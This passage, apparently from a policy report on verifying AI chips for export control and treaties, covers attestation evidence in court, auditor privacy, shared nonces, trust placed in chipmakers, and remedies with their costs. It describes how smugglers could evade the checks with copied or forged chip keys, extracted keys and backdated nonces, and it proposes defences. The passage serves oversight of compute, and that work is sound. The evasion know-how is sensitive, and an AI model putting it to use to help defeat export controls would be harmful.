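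For the H100 in the sample record, an engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the verifier works reliably, and attach the audit results. A records officer could certify under Rule 902(14) that the evidence file has the same hash as the one from March 2027. The log's inclusion proof would help the prosecution answer a claim that BIS had created the record after the indictment.

The court must still decide whether to admit an authenticated record and what it proves. The defense may object that the record is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The same reasoning should help with a measurement that a chip signed automatically, but it would not cover an analyst's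 note that the operator "probably altered the firmware". In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on laboratory analysts' sworn certificates in a criminal trial without giving the defendant a chance to question the analysts, so BIS should expect its own analysts to testify.

A failed check is also a small part of most export cases. It shows that a chip reported an unapproved measurement, but a smuggling charge depends on who moved the chip, where it went and what they knew. A chip that has disappeared provides no signed evidence. The authority can only show that it sent nonces and received no valid answer, and the operator may claim that the requests never arrived. The authority could require the operator's server to sign a receipt for each nonce, which would show that the request arrived even if no chip report followed.

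### Keeping operators' secrets from auditors

Auditors need enough information to find errors, but the full archive would show them how many chips each company owns, where those chips are and which have outdated firmware. A log can avoid most of this exposure by holding only hashes of the records, as the SCITT standard permits. The authority should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that outsiders can't test guesses about its contents.

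Even when the log contains only hashes, an observer can learn something from their timing and number. If 8,000 entries appeared each night just after a large data center's scheduled check, an observer could estimate the size of the site. To make this harder, the authority can combine results from many operators and shuffle them before adding them to the log.

Auditors can search for unexamined chips using pseudonyms. The authority gives them copies of the registry and the list of results, with each chip's identity replaced by the same pseudonym in both. The auditors can then look for chips without a recent result and ask for a chip's real identity only if the authority can't explain the gap.

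Pseudonyms don't work for repeat appraisals because the certificate identifies the chip, and auditors can't check the signature without the certificate. Auditors therefore have to see the original file. They could use a computer in the authority's building that has no outside connection, and take away only the outcomes. Fossati and colleagues advise letting verifiers omit raw evidence from the results they send, so the licensing officer's copy need not contain it.

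Newer methods may reduce the exposure further. IETF's *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), an early draft, would restrict sensitive evidence to authorized verifiers and limit what others can learn from results. One of its methods, selective disclosure, lets the holder of a signed result reveal some fields and hide the rest without invalidating the signature. The draft also covers zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An operator might use one to prove that all its chips in Malaysia had passed that month without revealing how many it had. An authority should wait for tested software before relying on these proofs.

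### How treaty members could repeat an appraisal

A treaty body could let each member state check its results as follows:

1. The body publishes its policy, the verifier's source code and the log's checkpoints.
2. A member chooses entries at random from the log.
3. The body supplies the evidence, manifests, revocation data and result for each entry, along with its inclusion proof.
4. The member runs its own verifier and compares the outcomes.

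The treaty body can't substitute a cleaner file after learning which entries the member has chosen, because the hash of the original is already in the log. Random selection also limits the member to seeing a small part of another state's fleet. If the host state objects even to that, the member's engineers could run their own verifier in the treaty body's building.

A member that repeats an appraisal can confirm that a chip signed a particular nonce, but not when the treaty body chose that nonce. Staff at the body who were helping an operator could give the operator a nonce weeks early, collect a signed report while the chip was still in place, and present that report after the operator had sold the chip.

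Members can prevent this by contributing to the nonce. Each morning, every member sends the body a random number, and the body hashes them all together to get a shared value, *S*. For each check, the body adds its own random number, *r*, and calculates:

nonce = H(*S* ∥ *r*)

A standard 256-bit hash produces the 32 bytes that NVIDIA's software requires. The body later reveals *r* so that members can repeat the calculation. A member that kept its own number secret until that morning then knows that nobody could have calculated the nonce earlier, even if every other member and the body's staff worked together.

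When two verifiers disagree, the members should first compare the hashes of the inputs, since one state may have used an older policy or newer revocation data. If the inputs match, at least one program has a fault, and engineers from both states can run both programs step by step on the same file to find where their results first differ. The inspected state should not face a penalty during this work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions wherever a verification system could also be used for enforcement. A treaty could apply that rule to any penalty based on a chip's result, and also require several states' verifiers to agree.

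## What must still be taken on the chipmaker's word

An authority that runs its own verifier must still take the chipmaker's word for seven things it cannot easily check. Any of them could be false because the chipmaker made a mistake, acted dishonestly or obeyed a secret government order. The table lists the main danger in each case and whether the authority's verifier would detect it.

| What the authority takes on trust | What could go wrong | Would the verifier notice? | What reduces the risk |
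|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity key exists only inside one chip | Someone at the factory keeps a copy, or certifies a key that belongs to no chip | No | Public log of certificates, matching certificates to chips, unplugging tests |
| Approved firmware is harmless | It contains a hidden function or a serious bug | No | Independent review of the source code |
| The chip measures everything important | Someone alters a part that it does not measure | No | Experiments on test chips, evidence from the main processor |
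| The chipmaker signs only the firmware it publishes | It signs a special version for one customer | Usually, unless a false manifest comes with it | Public log of manifests |
| Revocation is prompt and fair | A stolen key stays valid, or honest chips lose their certificates | Only in the second case | Logged revocations with reasons, the authority's own list |
| The chipmaker discloses hardware flaws | It keeps quiet about a way to extract keys | No | Reporting deadlines, outside researchers |
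| Every authority gets the same answers | One authority receives a more lenient manifest | Not on its own | Comparing copies, public log |

### Copied keys and chips that do not exist

A signature identifies a chip only if the chip's private key exists nowhere else. Gu and colleagues infer that only one security processor on the H100 can read the key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses. This restriction protects the key only after manufacture. The key could come from a random number generator on the chip or from a factory computer, which could keep a copy. Someone with the copy could answer the authority's nonces from an ordinary server in Malaysia after the real chip had gone to China, and the verifier would find a valid certificate chain and a correct signature.

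Estonia's rules required the manufacturer of its national ID cards to generate each private key inside the card's own chip. The computer scientist Arnis Parsovs studied the country's public register of card certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some keys elsewhere and had even put the same private key into different people's cards. Checking cards one at a time would not have revealed the shared keys, because each card worked. An authority should likewise search its archive for AI chips that share a public key, although this would not reveal a copy of a private key kept outside any chip.

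A chipmaker, or an intruder in its systems, could also certify a key that has never been in a chip. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar's signatures were genuine. A chipmaker may have to protect many places where certificates are issued. NVIDIA, for example, has separate issuing authorities at the factories for its switch trays.

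False certificates would help a smuggler who used them from the start. The smuggler could register 320 invented identities at a licensed data center, run their keys on a single server and send the real GPUs elsewhere. An inspector could expose this by unplugging a rack. If the chips registered there still responded, their keys must be somewhere else. The same test works for copied keys if the inspector chooses the rack without warning.

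The authority can also ask how the chipmaker runs its factories. NVIDIA's device identity website has a section for certificate policies, which normally set rules for issuing certificates and protecting keys. Browser makers require regular outside audits of companies that issue website certificates, and an authority could require the same of every facility that certifies AI chips.

### Keys in the owner's hands

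In 2025 researchers recovered attestation keys from server hardware that they physically held, and they reported that GPU attestation was affected too, according to SecurityWeek. Such physical attacks matter more to an export authority than to most users of attestation, because the authority asks for evidence from the company that owns the hardware. That company can keep the hardware for years and may have a motive to cheat.

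An authority should therefore weigh a valid signature according to who might be cheating. A signature is good evidence that a reseller has not swapped labels or set out replicas, but it is weaker evidence when the suspect is a government laboratory or a smuggling ring with millions of dollars at stake. For large or suspicious sites, the authority should combine signatures with unannounced visits and the return of randomly chosen chips, so that a recovered key alone could not hide a missing chip.

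Intel and AMD made the affected processors, and neither company changed its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its protected virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says such attacks remain out of scope. NVIDIA's position on its GPUs differs slightly. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing addresses, but exclude "sophisticated" ones.

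This position is easier to defend for a cloud customer than for a regulator. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. A customer worried about thieves benefits from those guards, but they work for the operator, which is the party the regulator is checking.

Newer products have not clearly solved the problem. Intel's advisory includes Xeon 6, a recent generation of server processors, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires changes to processor hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin system that extends protection of customers' data across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, but this does not show that the keys are safe from an owner with a laboratory. Until independent specialists have tested that, an authority should assume that a determined owner might recover a key.

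Checking Blackwell chips in ordinary operation avoids some of this risk, because that check depends on the GPU's own key rather than on a protected virtual machine. But Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that well-equipped adversaries might be able to extract keys from GPUs as well.

### What a matching hash leaves out

A matching measurement shows that a chip loaded the firmware its maker approved, but not what that firmware does. Suppose a treaty relied on firmware that recorded how much computing a chip had done, and the approved version stopped recording when it received a certain message. Every chip with that version would still pass the check. An unintentional programming error could have the same effect.

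Outsiders would have trouble finding either problem, because most of the code behind confidential computing is closed source. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a conference talk and another in its patents.

An authority may also be unable to calculate the reference values itself. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asks whether anyone can reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply does not describe a way to do so. The authority could install official firmware on a test GPU and compare the results with the manifest. This would reveal any wrong values, but it would not show what the firmware does.

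The chipmaker can also change which measurements count as approved. NVIDIA did so after memory repairs made some untampered Hopper chips fail verification. It describes those failures as "not a security vulnerability", which is plausible. But an authority that accepts the new measurements is taking NVIDIA's word that only a real repair produces them. The authority could test part of this by asking NVIDIA to repair a GPU under observation and recording which measurements change.

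### What the chip does not measure

The chipmaker decides which parts the chip measures, and a verifier cannot notice a measurement that no manifest lists. The forum developer learned only by accident that the "driver" measurements do not cover the driver on the server.

The signed measurements may also be old. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so even a fresh signature may cover measurements from the last restart. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that hardware prevents changes to GPU firmware between loading and the next reset. If that protection works, old firmware measurements are still accurate, but the authority has to take the chipmaker's word that it works.

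The authority could determine much of what the measurements cover by experiment. It could switch one component at a time from one official version to another on its own test GPUs and record which measurements changed. If none did, the chip probably does not measure that component. This method does not work for circuits or start-up code fixed in the silicon, because the authority has no second version to load.

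The developer concluded that the main processor's attestation would have to cover the driver on the server. That would close a gap for a treaty that relied on the driver's reports, but it would require a protected virtual machine, and the authority would have to trust Intel or AMD as well as the chipmaker. The key-recovery research affects this kind of attestation, so an export office that only needs to know whether a chip exists may do better without it.

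### Firmware signed for one customer

NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but NVIDIA could sign a special version for one customer. A government might order it to. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing special software for a single iPhone. Apple, which would also have had to sign the software, fought the order. The government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

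The authority's verifier would usually detect a special firmware version, because its measurements wouldn't match any manifest. To pass, the chipmaker would also have to sign a false manifest or write firmware that reported the ordinary measurements. The second option is harder on the H100, because changing certain early firmware would also change the chip's attestation key and certificate. The authority should record these certificates and ask for an explanation when one changes without an update.

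### Revocation decisions

A chipmaker that learned of a stolen key might delay revoking the key's certificate to avoid embarrassment or to protect a customer. The verifier would keep accepting the key, and nothing in the evidence would look wrong. The authority can add the key to its own list of untrusted chips, but only if it hears about the theft from someone else.

Wrongful revocation would be easier to notice. If Washington ordered NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of every chip in a certain country, thousands of chips would fail verification on the same day. The operators could still show that the signatures were valid and that nothing else had changed. NVIDIA can also suspend a firmware manifest, and its list of supported versions gives each manifest's status. A chipmaker should therefore have to publish the date of each revocation or suspension and the reason for it, with a short delay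 for details that would help attackers. A treaty body could then ask for evidence of the reason before treating the affected chips as failures.

### Hardware flaws the chipmaker has not disclosed

Chipmakers usually learn of flaws before regulators do. In February 2017, researchers told the German chipmaker Infineon about a flaw that let attackers calculate some private keys from the matching public keys. About 750,000 Estonian ID cards contained the affected chips, but Estonia didn't learn of the flaw until the end of August. During those six months, a verifier would have accepted signatures that attackers might have been able to forge.

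A chipmaker's definition of a flaw also affects what it discloses, because it may decide that a physical attack it considers out of scope leaves it nothing to fix or announce. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. AMD nevertheless released fixes in December 2025 and listed the corrected firmware for each processor family. An authority could use such a list to set its minimum versions.

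A law or treaty could require chipmakers to disclose any flaw that might let someone forge evidence, whether or not they consider it in scope. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, requires a first warning within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A similar deadline for forged evidence would suit an export authority. Under a treaty, all members should receive the warning at the same time. Chinese rules already require companies to report product flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so Beijing might learn of a flaw in a Huawei chip long before Washington did.

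Disclosure rules work only if the chipmaker obeys them. The authority can also pay independent researchers to study chips it has bought, and legally permit them to publish after a fixed delay. This makes it harder for the chipmaker to hide flaws that the researchers are likely to find.

### Different answers to different askers

Suppose NVIDIA gave BIS a manifest that allowed one value at index 14, and gave Malaysia's regulator a manifest of the same name that allowed two. Both files would have valid signatures, and both verifiers would work normally. But a chip with the second value would fail BIS's check and pass the Malaysian regulator's. Neither regulator would know why until they compared the two files.

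Authorities can easily compare the chipmaker's signed files because they only have to exchange hashes. Two different signed files with the same name would be strong evidence against the chipmaker, which could not plausibly claim that someone else had written them. The difference might still have an innocent cause, such as a hurried correction, so the chipmaker should have a chance to explain it.

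Revocation data are harder to compare, because NVIDIA answers questions about one certificate at a time and the correct answer can change. But a "revoked" answer includes the revocation date. If NVIDIA told one authority that it had revoked a certificate on March 1, that would conflict with an answer it signed on March 5 telling another authority that the certificate was good. The authorities could find such conflicts by exchanging old answers, with pseudonyms in place of serial numbers for chips under investigation.

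### Remedies that keep the chipmaker as endorser

An inspector or server maker could issue its own certificates, but for most chips the chipmaker will remain the main source of endorsements. Six measures could make the chipmaker's claims easier to check.

#### Public logging

The chipmaker could enter every certificate, manifest and revocation in a transparency log. The authority's verifier would then reject any certificate or manifest without proof that it was in the log. This would stop the chipmaker from privately giving one authority a different file, provided independent witnesses confirmed that everyone saw the same log. The logs for website certificates show that the technology is ready and cheap.

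NVIDIA might object that a list of chip certificates would show competitors how many GPUs of each model it makes. It could instead publish a hash of each certificate combined with a random number, and show the certificates themselves to auditors. The list of hashes would still reveal the total number of GPUs, unless NVIDIA added dummy entries and disclosed them to the auditors.

A certificate log would be less effective for chips than for websites in one respect, because a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to notice a false certificate and complain. Someone therefore has to compare the log with a record of real chips.

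#### Matching certificates to production

Auditors could make that comparison by checking each chip model separately. The number of certificates should equal the number of chips sold, in stock, under repair and scrapped. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, which inspectors use to account for uranium, and notes that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers. Auditors would therefore have few factories to cover.

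Auditors should match each certificate with one serial number, one test record and one sale, because comparing total certificates with total production is too crude. If auditors could estimate production only to within 2%, a chipmaker could hide 20,000 false certificates among a million. Even 320 would be enough to disguise the loss of 40 eight-GPU servers. Auditors could also visit a random sample of buyers to confirm that the chips exist.

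This method would not reveal a copied key, because each chip would still match one certificate. Most of the work is ordinary auditing. Ten auditors would cost about $3 million a year, based on the average cost per post in BIS's request for new technical experts. A dishonest chipmaker could falsify its own records, so the auditors should also get figures from the factory, the packaging company and customs.

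#### Independent firmware review

The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) program provides a suitable format for reviews. A manufacturer hires an approved outside firm to examine a device's security, including its firmware source code. The firm publishes a short report that identifies the firmware version by its hash. A regulator could require such a report before accepting a new firmware version.

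The chipmaker would also have to explain how the hash in the report relates to the measurements in its manifest, which the forum developer could not work out. Without that explanation, the authority would know that someone had reviewed a file, but not whether the chip was running it.

The cost of a review depends on the amount of code. A first review by four people working for 12 weeks at $350 an hour each would cost about $670,000. Later reviews could focus on the changes. Reviewers are good at finding common mistakes, but a deliberate weakness can look like a common mistake or escape notice. Reviewers may also hesitate to criticize a company that pays them, so a regulator should choose them and collect the fee from the chipmaker.

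#### Source escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the chipmaker deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions, such as a disputed result or a bankruptcy. Storing the code is routine and costs little compared with reviewing it. But a deposit alone does not show that the code is complete or that the chips run it.

Since 2010, staff at a center in Banbury, England, have examined Huawei's source code for the benefit of the British authorities. In 2018 the center's oversight board reported that it could not yet show that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks, mainly because engineers could not build an identical program from the source. To avoid this problem, a regulator should require the chipmaker to deposit the compilers and settings along with the source code, and have an engineer rebuild the firmware before accepting the deposit.

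#### Laboratory examination

Laboratories can look for altered circuits, which firmware review cannot detect, by removing a chip's layers, photographing them and comparing the images with the design. In 2023 a German team tried this on four older chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three it missed were all in the most recent chip, a 28-nanometer design. The H100 has much smaller features and 80 billion transistors.

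Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design files as an open research problem. The chipmaker would have to share those files, which are among its most valuable secrets. Examination also destroys the chip. A laboratory would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration present in 1% of chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $9 million.

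If a chipmaker altered every chip, examining one may be enough to find the alteration. But a sample from one country would not reveal an alteration made only to chips sent to another. Each treaty member should therefore draw its own sample from chips already installed in its data centers, when the chipmaker can no longer choose which ones are examined.

#### Identity from differences between chips

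Every chip differs physically from others of the same design. Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by these differences instead of by a stored key. Rajaraman and colleagues' *5G CATS* paper of November 2026 cites the idea as a way to establish a chip's identity, as opposed to its location.

In Tee and Happel's test, many parts of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends partly on small physical differences, so it serves as a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a seed, a number that changes the race and prevents an operator from reusing an old answer, as a nonce does.

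Before sale, someone runs the test on each chip with many seeds and records the answers. Later, the authority sends the chip one of those seeds and compares the new answer with the record. Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. Matching a single run to the recorded fingerprints identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100%.

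The sample was too small to support use across a large fleet. The 95% confidence interval for the second result allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 wrong answers a day among a million chips checked once a day. The researchers have not yet established whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or run at different temperatures.

Registering a chip could take hours. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the researchers recorded eight runs per seed. An authority that wanted a new seed for every daily check over five years would need about 1,800 seeds, which would take nearly 12 hours to register on each chip. At $3 an hour for a GPU, this would cost about $35 per chip. If the checks were weekly, registration would take less than two hours.

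The test's slowness is a problem for location checks. If an operator found a way to run it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide about 2,900 km of optical fiber. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk, and they do not claim to have ruled out a simulation that could imitate a GPU the operator does not have. They suggest developing several different tests so that an attacker could not prepare for all of them.

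The proposal could still reduce dependence on the chipmaker more directly than any other remedy here. If an authority registered chips itself when they reached a data center, it could later recognize them without relying on the chipmaker's keys, and a copied or extracted key would not be enough to impersonate a chip. But the fingerprint does not identify the firmware, so the authority would still need reference values.

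#### Cost and priority

| Remedy | Main risk it addresses | Approximate cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public logging | Different answers to different authorities | $10,000 a year per log | Ready for use |
| Matching certificates to production | Certificates for chips that do not exist | $3 million a year for ten auditors | Established auditing methods, new to AI chips |
| Independent firmware review | Hidden functions and bugs | $670,000 for a first review | In use for data center hardware |
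| Source escrow | Loss of access to the code | Low for storage; review costs extra | Established, but weak without identical builds |
| Laboratory examination | Altered circuits | $9 million for 300 chips, plus laboratory work | Research stage for advanced chips |
| Physical fingerprints | Copied or extracted keys | $35 per chip for five years of daily checks | Prototype tested on 24 GPUs |

The figures for auditing, review, laboratory chips and fingerprints are rough estimates based on the assumptions above. An export authority should begin with logging, because it is cheap and makes the other evidence harder to change later. It should then match certificates to production, because false identities directly enable smuggling. Firmware review is more urgent for a treaty that relies on the chip to record or limit its own activity.

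### How much independence the authority gains

Skeptics argue that having the regulator run the verifier instead of the chipmaker changes little. The regulator's software checks signatures and compares measurements with reference values, but the chipmaker decides which keys are genuine and which values are correct. A chipmaker willing to falsify a verdict could falsify a certificate instead. On this view, the regulator pays engineers to recompute a result the chipmaker has already determined, and the public may believe the check is more independent than it is.

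Supporters reply that a false endorsement leaves more evidence than a false verdict. Suppose a sales manager at the chipmaker wants 320 altered GPUs in Malaysia to pass. If the chipmaker runs the check, a colleague could add an exception for that customer and delete it the next day, and the authority would receive only a pass. If the authority runs the check instead, the chipmaker has to sign a manifest that allows the altered firmware. The authority keeps a copy, other authorities may download it, and an investigator could still find it ten years later.

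Skeptics are right that these checks would not reveal a weakness the chipmaker had built into every chip. A hash of firmware with a hidden function looks like any other hash, so keeping the manifest forever would not reveal the function. The record would help only if a reviewer, a leak or a whistleblower later exposed what the firmware did. It would then show when the chipmaker had approved the firmware and which chips had run it.

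Supporters are right that moving the verifier to the regulator helps against favors for particular customers, mistakes in the checking software and pressure to overlook a particular failure. These problems seem more likely than a secret design shared by every chip, because they require fewer people and less preparation. They are also what an export office would worry about most, so the move is worthwhile for that office even if it leaves several of the seven dependences in place.

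Storing every manifest adds little protection unless the authority also compares copies, repeats appraisals or matches certificates to chips. Logging and matching certificates therefore deserve funding from the start, even if that means writing a simpler verifier.

### Checking a rival's chips

A government can take more on trust from a domestic chipmaker because it has other ways to check the company's claims. BIS can demand records from NVIDIA and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. NVIDIA's staff and executives could go to prison for knowingly giving federal investigators false information. BIS will not catch every lie with these powers, but they make it dangerous to sign a false endorsement.

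China has no such power over NVIDIA's headquarters, and it worries about American power over the company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced an inquiry into the H20, a GPU NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned that the chip might contain features to track its location or shut it down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Within days, NVIDIA replied, "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware."

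A Chinese verifier that used NVIDIA's published endorsements could have shown that an H20 was running firmware NVIDIA had approved, but China was asking whether the approved firmware or the chip itself contained a hidden function. The verifier would still have helped detect whether a reseller or shipping company had altered the firmware in transit.

NVIDIA also argued that optional software under the user's control is different from a hardware backdoor. That distinction is fair, but it applies less to some foreign cloud providers, because NVIDIA later decided to require them to use Fleet Intelligence. A suspicious government might wonder what else Washington could persuade NVIDIA to require. NVIDIA has said that product security needs "independent validation", so it would have difficulty objecting in principle to outside review.

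American officials would face the same difficulty if a treaty covered Huawei's Ascend chips. They would have to consider whether Beijing could order Huawei to certify extra chips or approve firmware with a hidden function, which can't be checked even with flawless verifier software. A promise from Huawei would probably reassure them no more than NVIDIA's promise reassured the Cyberspace Administration.

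*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are a proposed alternative that would put a separate monitoring processor and each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), hardware that enforces one country's export controls does not have to be trustworthy to every other country, though greater trust would help sales. The paper contrasts this with a treaty between rivals, which needs that trust from the beginning.

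In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call for open designs that every party can inspect, and a supply chain that all parties can monitor for the enclosures and processors. This would let rivals examine the part that makes the claims without trusting the AI chip's maker. Petrie and colleagues expect some version to be technically feasible but acknowledge that early versions may be less secure.

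In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a similar change of approach, with special verification hardware installed in data centers and a shared data center that all sides have checked. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes major investment, so it is not a forecast that such a system will exist in five years.

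Baker and colleagues include security features in AI chips as one of six possible layers of treaty verification. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this layer and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Their other layers include devices outside the chip, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. A state could use the chipmaker's endorsements alongside these methods, so that it would not have to judge a rival's compliance by a passed chip check alone.

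A failed check may deserve more weight than a pass. Huawei would have little reason to publish endorsements that made honest Chinese operators look guilty. If an Ascend chip failed a check against Huawei's own reference values, the United States would have good grounds to request an inspection, even if it disregarded the thousands of chips that passed.
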